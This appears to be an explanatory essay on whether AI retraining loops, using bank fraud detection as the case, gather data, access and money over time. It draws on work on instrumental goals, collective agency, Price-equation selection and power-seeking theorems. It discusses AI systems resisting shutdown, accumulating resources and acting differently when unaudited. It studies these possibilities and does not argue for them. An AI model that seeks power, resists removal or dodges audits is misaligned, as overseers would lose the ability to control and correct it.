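# Do distributed AI retraining loops tend to gather power?

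## What is an adaptation loop, and what would it mean for one to seek power?

An adaptation loop is the repeated cycle by which an organisation keeps an AI service useful against opponents, meaning people or systems that change their behaviour to get past it. The organisation deploys a model, collects data on how it performs, retrains it, tests it with mock attacks, approves the new version and deploys again. Spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors depend on such loops. A spam filter that nobody retrained would lose its value as spammers learned what it blocks.

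Writers on AI safety have long worried that a capable AI agent might gather resources and resist shutdown, since both would help it achieve almost any aim. Adaptation loops raise a related question even when they contain no such agent. A loop consists of a statistical model, some software and several groups of people with separate jobs, and perhaps none of them plans to make the service more powerful. After many rounds, the service could still hold more data, have access to more systems, spend more money and be harder to remove than when it started. Whether loops tend to produce this result, and whether that tendency should be called power seeking, depends partly on who decides what within each round.

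### One round at a bank

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes five layers of control that screen card payments for fraud. Rules at the payment terminal and transaction-blocking rules act within milliseconds, before the bank authorises the payment. Scoring rules and a machine-learned model then act in near real time and can block the card to prevent further fraud. Investigators are the last layer and the only one that needs people.

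The model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a common way to turn these scores into actions using two thresholds. The bank approves payments at or below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore determines which payments the software decides without an analyst.

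A round begins when fraudsters change tactics. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains that a group with enough stolen cards can run transactions to learn what the model treats as genuine, accepting that the bank will block some of the cards. Corrupting the training data is much harder, because outsiders generally cannot reach it and the daily volume of payments is far larger than anything they could inject. Fraudsters can also move fast. FICO's *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a vendor's account, describes sham merchants that reopen with new websites within hours.

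The bank learns of its losses far more slowly. Scoring a transaction takes less than a second, but confirming a fraud usually means contacting the client, which can take days or weeks according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction*. In a working system measured in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and most of the rest took a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the gap between a decision and its true label a blind period, and says fraudsters exploit it by changing their methods while keeping the statistical profile of honest customers.

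Some labels never arrive, and which ones are missing depends on the model. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this endogenous censoring. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. The current model's scores determine which alerts they see. Each model therefore influences which data will train its successor, although nobody at the bank decided that it should.

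Retraining comes next, usually every day. One design, in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), combines a classifier trained on investigators' recent feedback with another trained on the delayed labels, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each contributes. In the inner loop, the training algorithm fits each classifier's parameters to current data. In the outer loop, engineers choose the weight, the input data and the type of model by comparing results. Software can do some of the engineers' work. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tests an automated rule that responds to changing data by retraining the model, alerting staff or going back to an earlier version.

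Before release, a red team, whose job is to attack the bank's own system, tries to get fraudulent payments past the candidate model. Engineers can add the successful attacks to the training data. According to Lunghi and colleagues, this adversarial training makes a model considerably more robust against the attacks it has trained on, but it typically guarantees little protection against other types and can reduce accuracy when no attack is under way. The red team's choice of attacks therefore does much to determine which attacks the next model will resist.

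A manager then approves the release or holds it back. Deng separates the model's ability to rank payments from its authority to act on them. In this scheme, risk owners set the error rates they will tolerate, operations staff supply the audit rate and the limit on analysts' workload, and the manager receives a record of which score ranges the evidence supports automating. Analysts review payments in the other ranges. Deng also proves that past labels cannot show whether automated decisions will be correct without an assumption about how quickly fraud changes. Without that assumption, everything the bank has observed so far could be consistent both with every automated decision being correct and with every one being wrong.

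Audits in this scheme involve a trade-off relevant to power. Checking a payment that the software would have handled alone takes analyst time now, but can later justify handing more payments to the software. In trials with simulated audits on three sets of financial data, Deng's method authorised automation of 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases, assuming that fraud did not change between audit and decision. People still reviewed 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases, including audits.

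American regulators give the manager considerable discretion. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011 and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) reports that one of those agencies said the document sets no enforceable standards. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance covers conventional AI models but not generative or agentic ones. So it would cover the bank's fraud classifier but not an AI agent that ran the retraining.

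The bank deploys the new model, fraudsters notice that their old methods fail, and another round starts. A person or system makes a decision at every step, but none of these decisions is about how much data, access or money the service should hold ten rounds later.

### Bounded services and opponents who adapt

On one influential view, such systems are comparatively safe because they have no overall planner. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes comprehensive AI services as an alternative to advanced AI as a single agent with its own aims. A service does a task of limited scope and duration, such as translating a sentence, and has no goals that extend past the end of the task. A separate development process improves the service through further bounded tasks of designing, training, testing, monitoring and upgrading. Since developing new services is itself a service, the services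 together could in time do anything a general agent could do, and automated AI research could speed up further AI research without any system rewriting itself. Drexler also expects competition between services to help with safety, because independent critics and red teams can check each other's work.

A fraud service fits this description closely, since scoring a payment and a day's retraining are both bounded tasks. But the fit is imperfect because the service has opponents, so its work never ends. Unlike a translated sentence, which stays translated, a fraud model that works well this month gives fraudsters a reason to make it work badly next month. Anything that would help in later rounds, such as a new data source or the power to freeze accounts, therefore has a value it would not have for a single bounded task. Speed also becomes more valuable. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*,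 Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems that adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage over systems that do not, and over those that wait for a human. If they are right, a bank under attack will feel pressure to shorten steps such as the manager's approval.

Drexler acknowledges the difficulty in the same work, which lists unintended agent-like behaviour among the risks of AI services and calls for further study of the conditions that would prevent it. It remains unclear whether bounded tasks still behave as separate tasks when an opponent who learns from each one joins them together.

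### Instrumental goals in a fraud department

The usual argument that AI agents would seek power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued in 2014 that agents with widely different final goals would probably share several instrumental goals, which are goals useful for many different ends. Drexler lists five of these shared goals, and each has a plausible counterpart at the bank.

| Instrumental goal | Why it would help an agent | Counterpart in the fraud service |
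|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent has to exist to reach a later goal | Lending, login and customer-service systems come to rely on the fraud scores, so removing the service becomes difficult |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that loses its goal will not reach it | "Losses prevented" remains the measure of success after managers start to worry about wrongly blocked customers |
| Cognitive enhancement | Greater intelligence widens what the agent can do | More customer data and larger models sharpen the scores |
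| Technological perfection | Better tools widen what the agent can do | Deeper system access lets the service freeze accounts as well as score payments |
| Resource acquisition | Control of more resources widens what the agent can do | A larger budget pays for computing, audits and investigators |

The industry's own statements show the pull towards data. FICO tells banks that good fraud prevention requires combining internal records with outside sources, including device identifiers, location and behavioural biometrics. FICO is a vendor, so its advice is weak evidence about what banks need, but it does come from a participant in these loops that has a reason to enlarge them.

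Bostrom's argument concerns agents whose goals lie in the future, a condition that Drexler stresses. The fraud classifier has no such goal, since it only maps a payment to a number. If the counterparts in the table appear, they must have another source. One possibility is what Drexler calls a tropism, a system-wide tendency that arises from many local incentives without a plan. A bank that noticed all five counterparts would still not know whether they came from an agent, a tropism or a series of sensible purchases.

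### Accumulation, pursuit and planning

The phrase "seeks power" can carry three claims of rising strength, and each calls for different evidence.

Accumulation means that the loop ends up with more power than it had. An observer can check this by recording, over many rounds, how many customer data fields the model reads, which systems it can change, what it costs, and how many other processes would stop without it. These measures need a baseline, because a bank that doubles its card business will spend more on fraud detection whatever its loop is like. Growth per payment is therefore more informative than total growth. Even accumulation measured this way could still have an ordinary explanation, such as a manager who made a good decision every time.

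A loop pursues a kind of power if it finds another route to it when one is blocked. Suppose the bank's privacy office cuts off a feed of customers' phone locations. If the loop had merely accumulated the feed, nothing equivalent would replace it, though engineers might improve detection in some unrelated way. If the loop pursues location data, an equivalent comes back within a few rounds. The retrained model might start to rely on internet addresses and shop terminals that reveal the same movements, or a bad red-team result might lead engineers to buy a similar feed elsewhere. A single recovery is weak evidence of pursuit, because any decent training method shifts weight onto whatever related inputs remain. The evidence would be stronger if the loop regained the same kind of power after several different blockages, by a different route each time.

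Planning means that the loop models its overseers and acts to get round them. Planning can look very like pursuit from outside, since trial and selection can also produce a model that gets past a check. But selection should get past a new obstacle only after some versions have failed against it, while a planner may succeed at the first attempt. A planner's behaviour should also depend on what the overseer will see. To test for planning, the bank could introduce an approval rule that no earlier version had met, and audit only some rounds. If the first candidates under the new rule used a forbidden stand-in for location only when no audit was due, selection would be a poor explanation.

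People complicate all these tests. A head of fraud who hides the purpose of a data purchase from the privacy office is planning, but that is office politics, and we learn nothing new about loops from it. The case is more interesting if the outcome would be the same with a different head of fraud. This is roughly what the AI researcher Andrew Critch means by a robust agent-agnostic process.

### When a group counts as one agent

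Asking what a loop would do if someone blocked its path is close to how recent formal work defines agency. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as one agent when doing so correctly predicts its behaviour, including after someone intervenes. Their definition makes no claim about inner experience or shared intentions.

The construction uses two causal models. The detailed model contains every member of the group, with each member's policy as a variable that can respond to other policies and to the environment. The coarse model replaces the group with a single decision-maker. One mapping, τ, translates detailed outcomes V into coarse outcomes V*, and another, ω, translates interventions. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that the mapping covers,

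P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model. A decision-maker in the coarse model counts as an agent with a given utility function if its policy maximises expected utility in every situation. Any policy passes this test if the utility function is constant, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two situations.

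Their main example comes from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. An actor-critic system has two parts. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and the critic tries to make the predictions accurate. Neither part maximises reward itself. Suppose there are two actions and two possible states of the world, action a leads to state 1 with probability s(a), and the chance of reward is r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1. A critic that minimises squared error will settle on the prediction

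q(a) = (1 − s(a)) r₀ + s(a) r₁.

That is the true expected reward of action a. An actor that picks the action with the larger q therefore picks the one a reward-maximiser would pick, and it still does if someone changes s or r, provided the critic has caught up. The single-agent model is valid, and under it the actor and critic together have an incentive to influence the state of the world. Standard single-agent analysis finds no such incentive in either the actor or the critic alone.

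The bank's loop can have the same structure. Retraining selects the candidate with the best result on the evaluation team's test, and the evaluation team revises the test so that its results predict real losses. Together they would behave as a single system that minimises losses, though neither group selects models by real losses. The rival hypothesis, which bears on power, is that the loop has a different utility function, such as keeping access to customer data. The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour as long as more data means fewer losses. The bank could distinguish them by adding a data feed with no useful signal and charging the team for it. A loop that minimises losses would drop the feed, while one whose effective objective had become data would keep it.

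Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if its members' policies stay fixed whatever happens around them and the coarse model preserves every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends. (The proof assumes that every intervention in the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed one.) A fraud service with a frozen model and frozen rules could meet these conditions. A service that retrains does not, because retraining is meant to change its policy in response to what fraudsters do. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the loop is an agent.

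Agents that share a goal don't always act as a single agent would. In one of their examples, two agents with identical payoffs each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both start at 0, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair can stay at an outcome that a single agent would never choose. A retraining team and a red team that both want less fraud may be stuck in the same way.

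How well a group can be modeled as a single agent also depends heavily on the procedure that combines its members' choices. The same paper simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on pollution levels, and tested how well a model of each country as one agent predicted the results when citizens' preferences changed. Compared with a baseline that assumed no change, the single-agent model cut prediction error by 95.0% under a mechanism that rewards honest reporting of preferences and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Agency in this sense is a matter of degree, and a bank's approval procedure could raise or lower it. However, the simulation is a proof of concept, and the framework describes systems that have settled into equilibrium. Fraudsters and detectors may instead keep adapting to each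 other in cycles, which these models do not capture.

A loop could pass this test and still fall well short of planning, since passing requires only that its behaviour fit a goal. A group can also gain abilities without gaining a goal. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities, which a group has and its members lack, from emergent goals, which are worth ascribing to the group only if they help predict its behaviour. One termite cannot build a mound but a colony can, and the goal of building a mound predicts the colony's behaviour far better than any single termite's. They also give a software example, a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but together they might steadily shift users' political views.

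At the bank, a location feed, a device-recognition tool and the power to block cards could together let someone follow a particular customer and cut off that customer's spending, which none of the three allows alone. This new capability would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It would be evidence of a goal only if assuming that the loop was trying to keep the capability made it easier to predict how the loop behaves under interference. Hammond and colleagues suggest that such a goal could arise without any single component aiming at it, because components that come to rely on one another may acquire self-preservation as a goal of the group.

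In early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and called the subject speculative. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats group agents that emerge from a market of AI services as a possibility. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) is more concrete. It documents AI agents that shared a message board and came to treat common conventions and assigned roles as binding. One agent did much of the coordinating, but the project had no single author. The paper adds that philosophical accounts of group agency generally require much more than coordination. The agents could also read and write about their own collective, which a fraud classifier cannot do, so the case is mainly relevant to loops where language-model agents have taken over the retraining, testing or approval.

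## Why would a loop with no planner gather resources?

A bounded task such as scoring a payment gives software no reason to store up data or money for later. Drexler bases this point on another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a very capable system can have a goal that ends within seconds. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked around 1990 that even a narrow goal can call for enormous resources, since playing the best possible game of chess might require turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. But practical tasks have limits on cost and delay, and Drexler argues that these limits make long-term hoarding wasteful.

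Drexler nevertheless expects the instrumental goals to appear in the system as a whole, as tropisms.

### Five tropisms and no will

AI systems typically gain resources by competing with other services to provide something of value, or else through theft and fraud. For example, a bank that saves money with a fraud-detection service has a reason to pay for more of it. Self-preservation works similarly, because owners keep software that is useful and does not disrupt its own operation, and scrap the rest. Designers also build most machines to avoid destroying themselves. Drexler gives self-driving cars as an example and missiles as an exception.

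Goal-content integrity is a weaker parallel. Owners need their software to keep doing its job, so they pay for security services that prevent tampering, but those services also let the owners upgrade or replace the software. Bostrom's agent would resist a change to its goal, whereas anyone with the right credentials can change the goal of a well-secured fraud-detection service.

Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection appear only across the economy as a whole, where AI research makes more capable systems possible and competition improves hardware and software. Drexler finds that this research consists of many loosely connected tasks, each with its own goal. A bank can benefit from these advances even if its own loop contributed nothing to them, so yearly improvement in its fraud models is poor evidence of what its loop tends to do.

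Participants in the global economy already pursue all five goals, and Drexler treats that economy as the standard example of a diffuse intelligent system. He says it can be useful to speak of an economy or an ecosystem as having a will, but neither is equivalent to an agent that has one. Drexler warns against two bad arguments. The first is that any system with strong combined abilities has the properties of a wilful, rational agent. The second is that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue instrumental goals, which is circular, because only an agent does things to reach goals.

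Tropisms therefore support the claim that a loop accumulates resources, but given Drexler's denial, we can't infer directly from this that it plans. Whether it pursues resources remains an open question. An economy that runs short of one fuel finds substitutes through the price system without anyone planning the switch, and a loop might replace a lost data feed in a similar way.

Drexler warns that coupled services may behave like agents without anyone intending it. This leaves open the possibility that a loop with no planner could gather resources, because there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, or between rational maximisation and reactive behaviour shaped by blind evolution. Drexler wants research on how to design services that stay stable and transparent, and on what systems with unintended agent-like behaviour would look like. People may also deliberately build highly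 adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and Drexler considers these particularly difficult.

In 2023, after large language models had arrived, Drexler returned to the subject and put more weight on evolution. Developers favour models that are smaller and cheaper to run, so efficiency improves. But more capable models attract more demand, so more copies run, using more resources in total and causing more unexpected effects. Drexler concluded that Darwinian pressures bring out agent-like tendencies over evolutionary time, and that AI can evolve fast. Similarly, a bank's computing cost per payment could fall while its payment service takes up more of the budget.

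### Selection without foresight

Evolutionary biology has an equation for the pressures Drexler describes. George Price derived it for genetics and then generalised it, and Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that it also applies to non-biological collections. To use it, an analyst has to name a unit of selection, the set of units in competition, the trait of interest and a measure of success. For a fraud service, the units could be versions of the model, and the set could be all the versions in use. The trait could be the amount of customer data a version reads, and success could be a version's share of the next round divided by its share of this one. Neither the versions nor the people who choose between them need to plan more than one round ahead.

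Call the trait z and success w, and let a bar mark an average over all versions. In the form that *The general version of Hamilton's rule* uses, with average success written out, the change in the average trait over one round is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

The covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of the two separate averages. It is positive when versions with more data access also tend to be more successful. The second term covers differences between a version and its own copies, where Δz is the difference and E takes the average over versions. If every copy is faithful, Δz is zero and only selection is left:

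Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Suppose a vendor installs four versions of a fraud model, each at the same number of banks. The versions differ in how many kinds of customer data they read.

| Data access | Relative success | Relative success after a charge for access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

A relative success of 1.10 means that 10% more banks use the version in the next round. Average access starts at 2.5 and average success is 1. The average of success times access is (0.90 + 1.90 + 3.15 + 4.40) / 4 = 2.5875, so the covariance is 2.5875 − 2.5 = 0.0875, and average access rises by that amount in one round. The banks may have looked only at how much fraud each version caught, and no version has a goal of reading more data.

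Now suppose the banks begin to count privacy risk. Each unit of access above 2.5 lowers a version's success by 0.1, and each unit below 2.5 raises it by the same amount. The last column of the table shows the result. The average of success times access falls to 2.4625, and average access now drops by 0.0375 a round.

The reversal is easier to see if the covariance is written another way. As Gardner explains, it equals the slope of the best straight line through success and access, multiplied by the variance of access, even if the line fits the data badly. In the original case, the slope is 0.07 and the variance is 1.25, which gives 0.0875. The charge lowers the slope by 0.1, to −0.03. A charge of 0.07 would have stopped the rise exactly. A bank could therefore, in principle, express the strength of the tendency to gather data as a price.

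Copies are rarely perfect, and the second term of the full equation matters when people edit them. If a privacy office trimmed 0.1 units of access from every new copy in the original case, average access would fall by 0.0125 a round even though selection still favoured more access. If engineers added 0.1 units to every copy, the average would rise by 0.1875, and more than half of that rise would come from their edits. To separate the effects of selection and editing, an auditor would need records of which versions the banks kept and what changed between each version and its successor.

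### What has to stay true for the rise to continue

The Price equation is an identity, meaning that it is true by the definitions of its terms. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that a team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself and defends it as a definition of selection. It therefore isn't evidence that loops gather data, though it does show what to measure. Forecasting over many rounds takes further assumptions because, as *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes, the equation in its most abstract form lacks the information to follow selection through more than one round.

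One assumption is that versions continue to differ. If success stayed fixed in the invented case, the version with access 4 would reach about 91% of installations after 50 rounds, and average access would be 3.91. The rise would then nearly stop, because selection cannot take the average past 4 until somebody builds a version that reads a fifth kind of data. A loop with no source of new variants would settle at the highest access among its existing versions.

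New versions must also inherit the old versions' access. A retraining job that reuses last month's data pipeline copies that access almost perfectly. If the bank rebuilt the pipeline for each release and asked the privacy office to approve every feed again, last month's access would be a much weaker predictor of this month's.

Access must also keep leading to success, and whether it does depends partly on the opponents. Phone locations might help a great deal until fraudsters learn to fake them, and then a version that relied on them could do worse than its rivals. Or fraudsters might learn to defeat every older signal first, making new feeds more valuable each round. The equation does not predict which of these will happen.

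The same mathematics covers the training of a single model. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from the Price equation a general form for one step of learning:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and f for the push towards better performance. M rescales that push, b covers effects such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. As a population of variants narrows around its average, the regression slope in the Price equation becomes the gradient that ordinary training follows. Natural selection and gradient descent are then special cases of one scheme. Frank says this is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

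At the bank, retraining in the inner loop cannot add a new data feed. Access to data changes only in the outer loop, so any tendency to gather data has to arise there.

### Wild selection and domestication

Hendrycks (2023) defends the broader claim that selection will make AI systems seek power, a claim that also has well-known critics. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that competition between companies and between militaries will produce AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He reasons that selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others.

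Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that an evolutionary process becomes less like the one that produced wild animals as intelligent agents direct it more. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders select for traits they want, such as docility, and they doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish machines under those conditions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or even sycophantic, and that nothing in this process would create a desire for dominance.

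These replies are fairly persuasive about motives but less so about accumulation, because the banks in the invented case were already acting as breeders. They chose versions for usefulness and got more data access along with it. A farmer who breeds only for milk yield may end up with cows that eat more, even though neither the farmer nor the cows had that aim. A docile and useful service might even gain access more easily than a troublesome one, since managers would have less reason to refuse it.

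Domestication protects the bank only if the breeder notices access and penalises it, as the banks did in the second half of the example. People may not do this accurately enough. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models lineages of AI systems that compete for computing power and capital and sometimes need human help to recover from shocks. If people help the lineages that serve them well, good behaviour can spread. But people may also restore self-directed systems by mistake, which gives those systems the benefit of human help without the competitive disadvantage of being aligned. If people's accuracy is below a minimum level, selection in the model favours no alignment at all. Otherwise, it can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour when the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone.

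A bank could make the same mistake by giving next year's budget to the whole fraud programme, regardless of which versions had kept within their data limits. The versions that exceeded the limits would then share the reward.

Despite this scepticism, Boudry considers selection a more plausible route to dangerous machines than instrumental goals. In Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in software as well as in living things. The instrumental argument, in contrast, depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking connects to motivation.

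### Which steps of the classic argument need a planner?

The classic argument is that agents are likely to pursue power because it is useful, and some versions add that this pursuit would endanger people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims and finds that defenders often prove one and assume the next. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

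Goal Realization doesn't require a planner because it is about what would help achieve a goal, not what anyone does. For example, location data can reduce fraud losses, or fail to, without any part of the loop representing that fact.

An agent with foresight can pursue resources because it expects them to be useful. In a loop, selection can have a similar effect without foresight, when a version that happens to have more access performs better and survives. Selection is slower and narrower than planning. It cannot favour a data source that no version has used, whereas a planner can seek a kind of power it has never held. Selection also doesn't produce pursuit in the stronger sense of finding new routes around a blockage, unless the loop generates enough variety for another route to appear.

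Thorstad objects to the step mainly because agents have several goals. Thorstad would find money useful for many things but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. A loop has a rough equivalent in the charge for access. The bank using the loop may care about things besides fraud losses, but these restrain the loop only if they affect which versions survive or what people change in them, so stating a value in a policy document is not enough.

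Part of Thorstad's optimism does not apply to loops. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. A fraud classifier has no moral understanding, so any scruples in the loop have to come from the people around it, or from language models that take over their work. However, the selection argument does not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In the invented case, access rises only while more access is beneficial, and only as far as the available versions allow.

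Tarsney (2025) formally defends part of the classic argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In this framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney considers an agent with randomly generated goals. The random process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of goals in advance and almost never produces complete indifference. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range of the second in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

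The proofs assume an agent that maximises expected utility, so this part of the classic argument most needs a planner, or something that behaves like one. A loop with no planner could still qualify if it passed Jørgensen and colleagues' test for treating a group as a single decision-maker. Even then, the assumption of random goals fits badly, because Tarsney uses it to represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants, and a bank knows a good deal about what its loop rewards. The bank would learn more from measuring how access affects success than from a theorem about agents in general.

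The formal result can mislead when applied to a loop, as the case of information shows. Tarsney points out that free information never reduces a rational agent's options, since the agent can always act as if it had not received it. But a classifier in training may learn accidental patterns from a useless feed and become less accurate, so more data can make a version less successful even when the feed is free.

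Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the ability to bring about the rare good ones, so the two may choose differently between the same options. Similarly, the general principle that power is useful would not settle a fraud team's choice between a new data feed and the authority to freeze accounts. Tarsney expects the principle to predict most for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less where many powerful parties constrain one another. A fraud service inside a regulated bank is clearly in the second situation.

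### A theorem that does not need optimal planning

Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most reward functions in certain environments, the best policy keeps options open and avoids shutdown. That proof assumed optimal decision-makers, and no real loop is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the optimality requirement. Their result instead requires that changing a procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

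They illustrate this with a version of the video game Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or Pac-Man survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. If a utility function gives death 10 points, the apple 5 and the cherry 0, death is the best choice. Swapping death's value with that of either fruit makes survival the best choice. Every set of values that favours death therefore has two rearranged versions that favour survival.

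The general theorem counts in the same way. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be a setting of the decision procedure, such as a reward function. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B. The rearranged settings must be permitted ones, and no two of them may coincide, even if they come from different starting settings. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given setting,

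(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

Each setting that favours A supplies n settings that favour B, and no setting appears twice, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The proof doesn't require the procedure to plan, or even to choose well. It applies to a procedure that picks an ending at random, and to one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only on a 1, but not to one that always picks death, whatever its settings.

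Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process and power seeking as a property of the policy it produces. This makes their theorem more relevant to loops than most of the literature on agents, because an adaptation loop is largely a training process. It also gives a reason to distinguish one loop from another, since some training processes are more retargetable than others. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, far more final screens are possible if the player leaves the first room. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out, so no choice of reward can redirect it to the rest of the game. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

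The bank's inner loop resembles DQN in this respect. Its list of inputs is fixed, so it cannot produce a service that reads new data, whatever measure of success the engineers choose. An outer loop that can add feeds and request permissions is more like Go-Explore. The bank also has a good reason to want a retargetable loop, because it must redirect the service whenever fraud changes.

In the theorem, "most settings" refers to a count of rearrangements and doesn't give the probability of any of them, so how much the theorem predicts remains an open question. Thorstad raises this objection to the 2021 theorem and expects many of the objections to apply to its successors. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. A bank's objectives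 aren't random either. Some rearrangements of a sensible objective would reward the bank for losing money, and no fraud team would use them.

Thorstad's other objection concerns how outcomes are counted. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an agent can move about freely but never leave. By the counting argument, most agents would then go to Dreamland. If that seems absurd because all the states in Dreamland are much the same, the original count of ways to stay switched on is also much less convincing. An analyst could change the count for the bank in the same way, by dividing "keep the present data" into a hundred slightly different outcomes and leaving "add a new feed" as one.

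A bank could avoid both problems by counting actual cases. Its engineers change the loop's targets from time to time, so it could check its records for how often the winning version under a new target needed more access than the old version. The theorem establishes that a tendency towards power does not require optimal planning, but only records like these could show whether a particular loop has that tendency.

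*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the theorem to an agent that faces a choice about shutdown unlike anything in its training. Many different goals would have produced the same behaviour during training. Suppose the agent could revisit n of the states open to it often enough to outweigh a single reward for shutting down. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice or the other lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% if there are nine such states. The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that training picked this goal at random from those that fit, and that the agent gives rewards far in the future nearly full weight. The first assumption does not hold for a fraud classifier. It might hold for a language-model agent that ran the bank's retraining, although the developers of that agent would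 have tried hard to keep training from picking its goal at random.

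## When does retraining reward changing the world instead of predicting it?

Selection can increase a service's access to data if versions with more access do better. A version can also do better by making the people it predicts more predictable. Whether a retraining loop selects for this second effect depends largely on how it compares versions.

### Predictions that alter their own data

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In the paper, θ stands for the deployed model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. In one example, a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves false. A later survey with the same main title (Hardt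 and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of drivers who crowd onto a road because a traffic service predicted it would be clear.

A prediction that influences its own target is performative. A fraud service makes such predictions all day, since fraudsters respond to what it blocks.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or error, of model θ on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

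PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated retraining does something slightly different. It fits each new model to the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is a stable point if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment returns the same model. It is a performative optimum if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. A stable point may not be a performative optimum.

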